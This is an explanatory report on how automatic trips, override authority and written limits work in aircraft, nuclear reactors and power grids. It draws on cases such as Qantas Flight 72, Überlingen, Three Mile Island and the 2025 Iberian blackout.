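The Airbus A330 had much better sensor arrangements, but one still pitched down on false data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending spikes (brief, wildly wrong values) to other systems. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries and another 39 needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling.

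The computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two spiked away from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out single spikes and most groups of spikes. But if another spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers could accept it as valid. They then responded to the false reading as they should to a real approaching stall.

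The spikes probably arose because the unit sometimes labelled one measurement as another, so that an altitude could arrive marked as an angle. The unit sent these values as valid data. Investigators knew of only three such episodes in 128 million hours of operation, two of them involving the same unit, and never found what triggered them. Peer review, safety analysis and testing in the early 1990s had all missed the weakness in the filter.

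The harm was limited because the wrong command lasted less than two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew recovered. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse, and classed it as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The rules allow a hazardous failure up to once in 10 million flight hours. One event in 28 million hours is within that limit, but the true rate is very uncertain with only one event. It could be as high as one in 6 million hours at 95% confidence.

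Airbus redesigned the filter so that no single data unit can affect it (ATSB, 2011). Every A330 and A340 had the same logic, and therefore the same error, so one correction protected them all.

### A fault in 6,000 aircraft

A shared error can force a manufacturer to act on its whole fleet within days. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in clear, smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, places the fault at a probable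 switchover between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers.

These computers, known as ELACs, turn the pilot's or autopilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. The NTSB has not said that a flight protection activated, and the event looks more like a fault in equipment that every command passes through. Such a fault is harder to bound, because a limit inside a protective function has no effect if the computer downstream of it moves the elevator on its own.

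Airbus identified the design of the ELAC software as a possible factor. Daniels (2026) writes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a recent release was susceptible to single event upsets, in which one high-energy particle flips a bit in a computer's memory. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act, and European and American regulators made its instructions mandatory the same day. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the Airbus fleet in service, according to *Single Event Upset*, a page from Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC).

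SIDC considers a particle the most likely trigger. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that some experts dispute whether radiation or the switchover was the root cause, and the NTSB had not settled the matter in its January 2026 update. Airbus and the regulators changed thousands of aircraft after one upset with minor injuries, without waiting for an answer. By contrast, after the Lion Air crash killed 189 people, the FAA had let the 737 MAX keep flying with a new procedure. The responses differed partly because airlines could replace the faulty ELAC software or computers at once, while Boeing had no corrected MCAS to offer.

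### Wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and Woods see MCAS as one case of a general danger that people have warned about since the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. An automatic system is literal-minded, meaning that it cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. It can therefore take an action that would be right in the situation its data describe but is disastrous in the real one. This matters most when the system is also "strong", with the authority to act without the crew's approval, and "silent", so that the crew cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next. Dekker and Woods add that such systems are often hard to redirect, as the Ethiopian crew's struggle with the trim wheel showed.

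Dekker and Woods argue that organisations keep making the mistake behind MCAS under commercial pressure. They note that a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single bad sensor. In their view, most readings of the accidents stop too early, because analysts either call MCAS a plain design error with a standard remedy or point out that the pilots had a way to escape. They want anyone who deploys powerful automation to treat its misbehaviour as a top-level failure in its own right. Woods (2025) extended the warning to AI agents in a December 2025 talk, *When AI agents misbehave*.

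Automation with authority over pilots can also prevent accidents. Envelope protection, for example, is meant to keep the wing from stalling. The benefit is hard to measure because flights on which the computers intervene usually end normally, but two accidents suggest its value. When an A320 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines, its captain could pull the stick fully back in the last seconds without risk of a stall, though the computers also limited how far he could raise the nose. Air France Flight 447 stalled after it had lost its usual protection. As for the harm, the ATSB knew of only one flight in 28 million hours on which the A330 and A340 filter had caused a pitch-down.

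These figures don't let us weigh accidents avoided against injuries caused, because we would need to know both numbers. They do make it hard to use MCAS as evidence against envelope protection. MCAS was there to adjust the feel of the controls, so it had almost no safety benefit to weigh against the 346 deaths it caused. Dekker and Woods don't ask designers to give up strong automation, but they play down the ordinary remedies too much. Comparing two sensors would probably have prevented both 737 MAX crashes, and limiting the total movement MCAS could command might have done so too. They are more convincing on why Boeing did not apply remedies that its engineers knew well.

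"Silent" also fits Qantas Flight 72 less well than some other cases, because the crew received many warnings and cautions, most of them spurious, before the nose dropped. They could see that something was wrong but not what the computers would do next, and that many spurious warnings can leave a crew as badly informed as no warning at all.

### Safe one by one, unsafe together

The wrong actions described so far all began with false data, but the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, shows that trips can also do harm when the readings are true. A generator disconnects itself when the voltage at its terminals climbs too high, because overvoltage can damage it. Disconnection is a safe state for the generator, but a power grid has no such state while people depend on it, and it needs most of its generators to stay connected.

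Engineers keep a grid's voltage down partly by having generators absorb reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work but strongly affects voltage. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power trips, the voltage rises for its neighbours. If the rise takes one of them over its limit, that generator trips too, and the voltage rises again. Lightly loaded lines also push the voltage up, so it rises further whenever a loss of generation empties a line.

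The European grid operators' association sets out the sequence in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Sevilla and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of the European grid |
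| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three groups of trips totalled about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. That was less than 8% of Spain's load, but it was enough to start a collapse that nobody could stop. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes this as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage.

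As the frequency fell, the last automatic defence in both countries was to disconnect customers to balance supply and demand, the usual remedy when generators are lost. ENTSO-E found that this could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

Some earlier actions had helped at the time but reduced the margin later. In the half-hour before the blackout, the grid's voltage and power flows began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol that damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range. During the oscillations, operators had to disconnect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low. They had to switch these back on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity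 was connected, and operators could not connect the rest in time.

Not every generator tripped correctly. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Small rooftop solar units disconnected even while the voltage on the main transmission network was within limits, according to a summary of the findings in World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. The panel also had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies, at least when it wrote its factual report in 2025, which makes it harder to say how many trips were premature. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to a combination of factors and assigns no liability.

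Even with correct settings, Spain had left little room between normal operation and the voltage at which generators disconnect. It allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run as high as 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Reactor engineers set a trip by working back from the damage they want to prevent, and they leave an allowance for error between normal operation and the trip. In Spain, the owners of thousands of generators had each set a trip to protect their own equipment, but the margin that mattered was the one for the whole grid.

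ENTSO-E's panel recommends revising the disconnection settings, having more generators actively control voltage, and redesigning the automatic defence plans to cope with fast changes in voltage. It considers these changes already technically feasible. But keeping a generator connected for longer at high voltage helps the grid at greater risk of damage to the generator, and its owner has little reason to accept that risk unless the rules require it.

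## Who may override the automation or depart from the rules?

In nuclear plants and aircraft, only certain people may override automatic protection or break a written rule. They usually hold this power, called delegated authority, under stated conditions and within limits, and must answer for how they use it. An airline captain, for example, can break most flight rules in an emergency but may have to explain each breach to the regulator afterwards.

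### The captain and the dispatcher

*§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A captain with smoke in the cabin may turn back without a controller's permission and exceed the usual low-altitude speed limit, but may not break rules when doing so wouldn't help deal with the smoke. The pilot doesn't need prior approval to deviate, but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

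At a US airline, the captain shares some authority with a dispatcher, a qualified person on the ground who plans the flight and follows its progress. *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* (2014), also in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the two jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can keep it on the ground. If either later believes it cannot be made safely, the dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight.

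The captain is in command in the air. According to a legal interpretation from the FAA (2010), a dispatcher who learns of an emergency must tell the captain, find out what the captain decides and record it. The dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's judgment. If the dispatcher can't reach the captain, the dispatcher may declare one and take whatever action seems necessary. This transfer of authority depends on whether the captain answers, which is easy to check.

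Delegating a task does not transfer responsibility for it. On charter flights, the airline's director of operations shares responsibility with the captain for starting, diverting and ending a flight. The director may delegate these functions, but under the Code of Federal Regulations "may not delegate the responsibility for those functions".

Commercial pressure can weaken a captain's authority even when the rules stay the same. In 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California after its crew struggled with a jammed stabilizer, and all 88 people aboard died. The FAA's *AC 120-101* notes that the NTSB later recommended telling airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to keep to the schedule.

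### Two instructions over Überlingen

Pilots must normally obey air traffic controllers, but TCAS, the collision avoidance system, can give them the opposite instruction. In 2002 airlines did not agree on which instruction took priority.

On the night of 1 July, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was flying west at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, with 60 passengers and nine crew. A DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying north at the same height. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft.

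*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), describes how the protection on the ground had already failed. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. His radar was not displaying conflict warnings because of maintenance, and he did not know this. The main telephone lines were also out of service, and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus on another radio frequency.

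| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb just as they start to descend | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and the captain obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
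| 13 | | The crew report their descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |

A copilot with no duties on this flight was sitting behind the Tupolev's two pilots. When TCAS gave its instruction, he said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second call ended the discussion. Nobody pointed out that TCAS was probably instructing the other aircraft to descend. The controller told the crew that the Boeing was to their right, but it was approaching from the left. He did not hear the Boeing crew report their descent, because both of its pilots began speaking at once and the Airbus called at the same time. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

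The written guidance was contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and the response to a "climb" instruction as a recommendation, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to TCAS. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the maker's guide to TCAS called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. Bashkirian had trained its crews to put the controller first, while DHL had trained its crews to put TCAS first. The Tupolev's crew had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

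Learmount, a journalist at Flight International, reported that pilots from British and Danish airlines and the Royal Air Force thought they would probably have followed the controller too, although they knew their procedures required them to follow TCAS. Following the controller had already nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001, when a controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller instead of TCAS, while the other aircraft was descending as TCAS had instructed. The 747's crew dived suddenly to avoid a collision, and nine people were seriously injured.

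### Giving TCAS precedence

In October 2002, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for flying, to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise. ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, which took effect on 27 November that year. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which contains the European version also used in Britain, requires pilots to follow the system's instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft".

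The United States had allowed this years earlier. FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) wrote into law an existing policy that let pilots leave their cleared path to follow TCAS, even outside an emergency. *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* still treats TCAS as an exception to the duty to obey a controller. But permission alone is not enough, because TCAS sends one aircraft up and the other down, and each pilot has to be able to count on the other to obey it. FAA guidance and the international rules therefore go further.

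Airlines and regulators had good reason to prefer TCAS in those last seconds. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS and is less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Pilots who rely on sight may be looking at the wrong aircraft. TCAS also coordinates with the other aircraft's system, whereas the Zurich controller had instructed only one crew.

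TCAS takes precedence over a controller only once it instructs the pilot to manoeuvre. Until then, the pilot must obey the controller, but *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a European safety bulletin, describes pilots who ignored controllers after TCAS had merely announced traffic. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS. Under *Regulatory Article 3235*, a British military rule, once a pilot is following a ground warning, the controller is no longer responsible for separating the aircraft from traffic affected by its manoeuvre. The controller is thus not answerable for a path that someone else has the authority to choose.

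FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) states that TCAS does not "alter nor diminish" the crew's responsibility or authority. A pilot must therefore obey TCAS but also recognise, within a few seconds, the rare case in which obeying would be dangerous.

Controllers need to know when they have lost authority over an aircraft, or they may keep giving it instructions. The FAA requires pilots to tell them as soon as possible. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's crew made their report 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, and the controller missed it. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

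Pilots made the same mistake again after the new rule. In June 2011, according to FlightGlobal, the pilots of a business jet over Switzerland obeyed a controller's instruction to descend, contrary to a TCAS warning, and created a high risk of collision with an Airbus A319. By then, engineers had also changed the TCAS software. The FAA says the version published in 2008 can reverse its instructions in more of the cases where one aircraft is following the other up or down.

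### Departing from a reactor's licence

Anyone who handles a US reactor's controls must hold a personal licence from the NRC, apart from trainees under supervision. Plant procedures authorise these operators to trip the reactor without a supervisor's consent whenever they believe its safety is in danger, or when a reading has passed its setpoint and the automatic trip has not acted. After the trip, a senior operator, who holds a higher licence, must be satisfied that it is safe before the reactor returns to power.

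Departing from the plant's licence is harder. The licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and list the equipment that must be working. In July 1982 the NRC's five commissioners voted unanimously to propose an emergency exception (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*), which became 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) the following year. The same exception now appears in Part 53, a newer set of rules for licensing reactors (*§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, Code of Federal Regulations).

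The exception allows "reasonable action" on three conditions:

- **Immediate need.** The action must be needed at once, in an emergency, to protect public health and safety. Avoiding an expensive shutdown doesn't qualify.
- **No adequate alternative in view.** No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection may be "immediately apparent".
- **Prior approval.** At least a senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it.

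Suppose the licence requires a certain valve to stay shut, but a pipe breaks and opening the valve seems the only way to get water to the core. A senior operator may approve opening it. But if the crew can lawfully use a pump that would clearly deliver enough water, they must use the pump, even if the valve would deliver more. If they learn a week later that another pump would have worked, opening the valve may still have been lawful, because the rule depends on what was apparent at the time.

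In an emergency, 50.54(x) lets the crew depart from a licence condition without asking the NRC first. Owners can't use this clause merely because a condition has become inconvenient. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* covers cases in which following the licence would force an unnecessary shutdown with no benefit to safety. In those cases, the owner must ask the NRC to suspend enforcement of the condition temporarily.

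NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that a senior operator is only the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them, and they need not hold an operator's licence or get a senior operator's agreement. This follows the chain of command, but a manager who has never run the reactor could approve a departure that none of its licensed operators supports. Plants may require both the manager and a senior operator to agree, as an industry template for security plans did.

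### Newer reactors and the grid

Part 53 also lets an automatic system refuse a request for power. Some plants adjust their output as demand on the grid changes, which is called load following. A grid operator may request more power than the reactor can safely supply at that moment, so § 53.740(f) requires that someone or something always be able to refuse. This can be a human operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with more cautious setpoints than those for the reactor's ordinary trips.

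At plants licensed under the older rules, a licensed operator at the controls must know of and consent to any use of equipment other than the reactor controls that could change the reactor's power. Part 53 ordinarily requires a licensed operator to monitor the plant during such actions, but it lifts this requirement during load following. A computer can therefore adjust the reactor's output to match grid demand, and another automatic system can block a change, with no operator watching each one. The blocking system's authority is bounded, because blocking a change leaves the output where it was. The weaker point is that an ordinary control system satisfies the rule even though its own faults can cause an emergency, which leaves the reactor's trips as the next layer of protection.

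The rules for operators are changing as well. Part 53 separates plants that depend on people to limit the effects of an accident from plants designed to do so without them. The second kind can use "generally licensed" operators, who get their authority by meeting qualifications in the rules instead of each applying to the NRC for a licence. Under § 53.740(h), one of these operators can approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence. That paragraph doesn't require different people to approve the action and take it, so the check by a more senior operator may disappear. The NRC is relying on the plant's design to make such decisions rare and less urgent.

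Part 53 separately allows departures from the licence in a national security emergency. The action must still be immediately needed, with no alternative apparent, but its purpose is to meet national security objectives passed to the plant through the NRC. These objectives could conflict with protecting the public nearby, which is the only purpose of the ordinary exception.

### Three Mile Island

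The worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant began with an ordinary fault, which operators made much worse by overriding the emergency cooling. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor tripped within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but failed to close, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room went out, which suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve's control signal was off.

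As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and concluded that there was too much water. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, because they would lose control of the pressure. But the water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam was pushing the level up while the total amount of water fell. Less than five minutes into the accident, the operators turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other. The leak continued for more than two hours before someone closed a backup valve. By then the top of the core was uncovered, and about half of the core eventually melted.

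The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They were allowed to turn it down, and they had acted as they were trained to. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had misread a stuck valve in the same way, but the reactor was at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn plant operators, but the company had not done so before the 1979 accident.

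Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC told owners of these reactors when operators could stop emergency injection. In most cases, the pumps had to have run for at least 20 minutes and the water had to be at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Operators could still override the automatic action, but first they had to check the condition that the Three Mile Island crew had misjudged.

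### Easy to stop, hard to override

Under these rules, one person can usually stop the activity, but continuing despite a doubt or weakening the protection requires a second person or a stated condition.

| Decision | To stop | To continue or override |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an airline flight | The captain's or dispatcher's doubt is enough | Both must sign |
| Running a reactor | Any licensed operator at the controls can trip it | A senior operator or manager must approve a departure from the licence, and only in an emergency |
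| Blocking a reactor trip during startup | The trip comes back automatically as power falls | The operator can block it only when enough detectors show that power has risen |

Requiring operators to meet a condition or get a second opinion before they override an automatic stop is sensible where an unnecessary stop costs money and a missed one can kill people. People under stress also misread instruments, as they did at Three Mile Island, and the requirement gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

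Under California rules in force since October 2017, any refinery employee, including contractors' employees, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury. Any employee may also recommend shutting down a unit because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order the shutdown. Leaving the final decision to that operator makes sense because a unit may need to be shut down in sequence.

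The rules followed a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in August 2012. Workers had spent more than two hours dealing with a leaking pipe while the unit kept running. The pipe then ruptured and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 people, all of whom escaped. About 15,000 residents sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Chevron's employees already had the authority to stop unsafe work, but nobody shut down the unit in time.

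A stop button that anyone may press can still go unused. Perez describes an escalator at a station near Boston where a man became trapped in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Perez also notes that stopping an escalator without cause can injure the people riding it.

The asymmetry fails if people take "stop" to mean "switch off". The action that leads to the safe state should be the easy one, and the crew may need to work out which action that is. At Three Mile Island, the harmful override was turning pumps off. At Davis-Besse in June 1985, operators had to restart equipment that protective devices had stopped. The plant had lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and an operator then pressed the wrong buttons, which shut off the backup supply as if a steam pipe had broken. Both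 backup pumps also tripped because they were running too fast. Operators opened valves by hand, reset the pumps and restored the water in less than 20 minutes. A ban on resetting tripped equipment would have taken away their best way of cooling the reactor.

In the air, overriding a faulty function may be the only way to reach a safe state. On 28 October 2018, the night before the Lion Air crash, the same Boeing 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. Boeing had made this override easy by putting two switches between the pilots and requiring no approval to use them. But the crew did not write in the maintenance log that they had needed to switch off the trim, and the next crew took off without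 knowing it.

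## Why are checklists and written limits needed beside automatic trips?

Plants and aircraft need checklists and written limits because a trip protects only against dangers that its designers could measure and answer with one fixed action. No trip sets an aircraft's flaps before takeoff. After a reactor trips, people still have to keep the core cool for weeks. If a backup pump breaks while a plant is running normally, someone must decide how long the plant may keep running without it. Written procedures cover this work, but they help only if people follow them.

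### What a checklist catches

On 30 October 1935, the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two of its crew. Nobody had released the lock that holds the elevator still on the ground. Pilots could not reliably remember everything they had to set before takeoff, so after the crash the Army's pilots wrote lists for each stage of a flight. The crash made checklists routine, but earlier ones existed. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, mention US Air Service lists from 1920 that included a warning not to trust any altitude instrument.

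Crews use written steps differently depending on how much time they have. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots may have less than a minute of clear thought, so they put on oxygen masks from memory and only then open the checklist. Airlines keep such "memory items" few and short. For most other emergencies, one pilot reads a step aloud and the other carries it out, a method known as read-and-do. For routine work such as preparing for takeoff, most airlines prefer challenge-and-response. The pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One then reads out each critical item, both look at it, and the other states its setting.

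Challenge-and-response gives two chances to catch a mistake, because the pilots check their memory against the list and also check each other. Read-and-do lacks the first check because the pilots do each step only as it is read, so if the reader skips a line, that step is missed.

Both checks depend on people looking. Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit with 42 crews of one US airline, on 72 flights, without telling the crews what the study was about. Some pilots recited the list at night with no light on the card. Some called out several items at once and got several answers back, and others answered before looking at the switch. Some pilots reading the list never looked up from the card to check the answer. Many of the pilots they interviewed said they had at some time looked at a wrong setting and seen the right one, because they expected to see it.

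Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988. When its crew reached the flaps item on the checklist, the first officer gave the required response in less than a second, although the flaps were up. In 1987, Northwest Flight 255 crashed at Detroit, killing 156 people, after its crew also never extended the flaps. Interruptions had delayed the taxi checklist until the aircraft was past the part of the airfield where pilots normally ran it. Both aircraft had an automatic warning for this mistake, but it failed each time.

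Making the list longer does not necessarily help. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines' lists for the same aircraft, the Boeing 757, from engine start to takeoff. One had 50 items and the other had 13. They also quote estimates from nuclear plants that people miss about one item in 100 on a list they can't tick off, and three in 1,000 on one they can. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing at least one item would be:

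| Length of list | Without ticking off | With ticking off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 40% | 14% |
| 13 items | 12% | 4% |

Boeing shortened its list, though, by leaving out whatever the 757's computers already monitored, so the list relied on automatic warnings like the two that had failed. On the other hand, pilots who fly many short trips a day tend to skip through a long list, so the 50-item version does worse in practice than the table suggests.

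Some remedies take almost no effort. Degani and Wiener want pilots to read back the actual setting, such as "flaps 15", because "set" and "checked" are too easy to say without looking. They also want pilots to say aloud when the checklist is complete. An electronic checklist can keep track of skipped items. In one simulator experiment they describe, crews made fewer errors with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, but took longer.

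### Emergency procedures that start from symptoms

Until 1979, US reactors generally had a separate emergency procedure for each type of accident. The crew had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure, and at Three Mile Island they misidentified it. These procedures were also little help when two faults occurred together. After the accident, the NRC had reactor owners rewrite their procedures so that operators could protect the core before they knew what had gone wrong.

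The Westinghouse version gives the crew six critical safety functions to maintain, in order of priority: keep the chain reaction stopped, cool the core, carry heat away through the steam generators, protect the reactor vessel from cracking, keep the containment building intact, and hold the right amount of water in the system. The crew still tries to diagnose the accident, but someone also checks the six functions repeatedly with short decision trees. If a tree ends in red, the crew normally leaves its current procedure to restore that function.

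The branch for losing the steam generators goes roughly like this:

1. Check the water level in the steam generators. If at least one has enough, this branch does not apply.
2. If none has, check the total flow of backup water into them. If the flow is high enough, the level should recover. If it is too low, the function is red.
3. Try to restart the backup pumps, then the main pumps, then any other source of water that can reach the steam generators.
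4. If the level falls to a stated minimum first, stop waiting. Start the emergency injection pumps and open the relief valves on the pressurizer, so that cold water enters the reactor and carries heat out through the valves.

In the last step, the crew opens the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island, but with the injection pumps running. The crew can follow the steps without knowing why the water stopped, but they need working gauges and must be willing to take a drastic step on time.

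During the 1985 loss of water at Davis-Besse, which had a different manufacturer but a similar procedure, the crew reached that last step. Both steam generators had boiled nearly dry. NRC investigators found that the shift supervisor delayed opening the valves because he expected to get the backup water running soon, and because opening them would have spilled radioactive water into the containment building. He was right about the backup water, but he had passed a written threshold because he judged that he could fix the problem first, and one success is little evidence that doing so is a safe habit.

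### Clocks that end in a shutdown

Written limits can also work as slow trips. A reactor's technical specifications say how long the plant may run when equipment they require is broken. A typical specification for a Westinghouse reactor requires two separate trains of emergency injection pumps. Suppose a pump in one train fails a test at 8 a.m. on Monday, and the other train can still do the whole job:

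| Time | What the operators must do |
|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | Declare the train inoperable, which starts a 72-hour clock |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Begin the required shutdown if the train is still out of service |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | Have the reactor shut down |
| Thursday, 8 p.m. | Have the cooling water below 350°F (177°C) |

If the second train also fails, the three-day limit no longer applies. The operators then have one hour to begin preparing and another six to shut the reactor down.

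A written limit on a pump fixes the trigger, the deadlines and the final state in advance, as an automatic trip does, and the deadlines lift only when the pump works again. But people, not a relay, must declare the pump inoperable and shut the reactor down if time runs out.

A delay makes sense here because a broken backup pump is not itself an emergency. Suppose the plant needs emergency injection once in 100 years and the remaining train fails once in 100 demands. The chance of needing injection during the three days is 3/36,500, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵, and the chance that the plant needs it and the remaining train fails is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, less than one in a million. An immediate shutdown would also carry some risk, because it disturbs the plant while a pump is out of service. Over a month, the chance of an unprotected emergency would be ten times as high, so the allowance has to end. Some US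 plants have NRC approval to calculate longer allowances from their risk models, up to 30 days.

Airlines have a similar document, the minimum equipment list. It names the items that may be broken at takeoff and gives the conditions and the time allowed for repair. In the United States, airlines must repair many items within three or ten days, not counting the day the fault is recorded. If a mechanic records a fault in a ten-day item on 1 March, the airline must fix it by the end of 11 March or stop flying the aircraft. The list applies before departure, when staying on the ground is a safe state. In flight, the crew uses a checklist instead. Degani and Wiener complain that minimum equipment lists, like checklists, differ between airlines and depend on the judgment of individual FAA inspectors.

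Both clocks allow hours or days, involve many people and leave a record that an inspector can read. This probably helps explain why operators generally obey them.

### The go-around that rarely happens

Pilots approaching a runway have much less time to act on a written limit. Airlines set a height, often 1,000 feet, by which the aircraft must be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and company rules normally require the crew to go around (climb away and try again). Like a trip, the rule has a threshold and a required action, but only the pilots can carry it out.

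Pilots seldom go around when an approach is unstable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, about 3,880 of every 100,000 approaches are unstable but continue to a landing. AIN's *Go Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives a similar figure, 3% to 5%, and calls the problem decades old.

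The exact rate depends on what counts as unstable. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a European programme that pools airlines' flight records, counts an approach as unstable if it meets three criteria between 1,000 and 500 feet, or one below 500 feet. Most airlines tell their pilots to go around for a single deviation at the set height. Statistics that exclude single deviations therefore miss some breaches of the rule, so compliance with the rule as written may be even lower than 3%, though the missed breaches are probably among the less dangerous ones.

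In the Foundation's full study, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) surveyed 2,340 pilots to find the reasons. Some had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years, and the researchers randomly chose which event each of them would describe. On a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable the situation had seemed, those describing a go-around averaged 4.2 and those describing a landing averaged 2.4. Across the survey, 56% of pilots recalling a go-around said someone in the crew had urged one, compared with 13% of those recalling a landing. Pilots who landed without trouble may remember less danger than there was. Still, pilots who had continued the approach tended to agree afterwards that they should not have.

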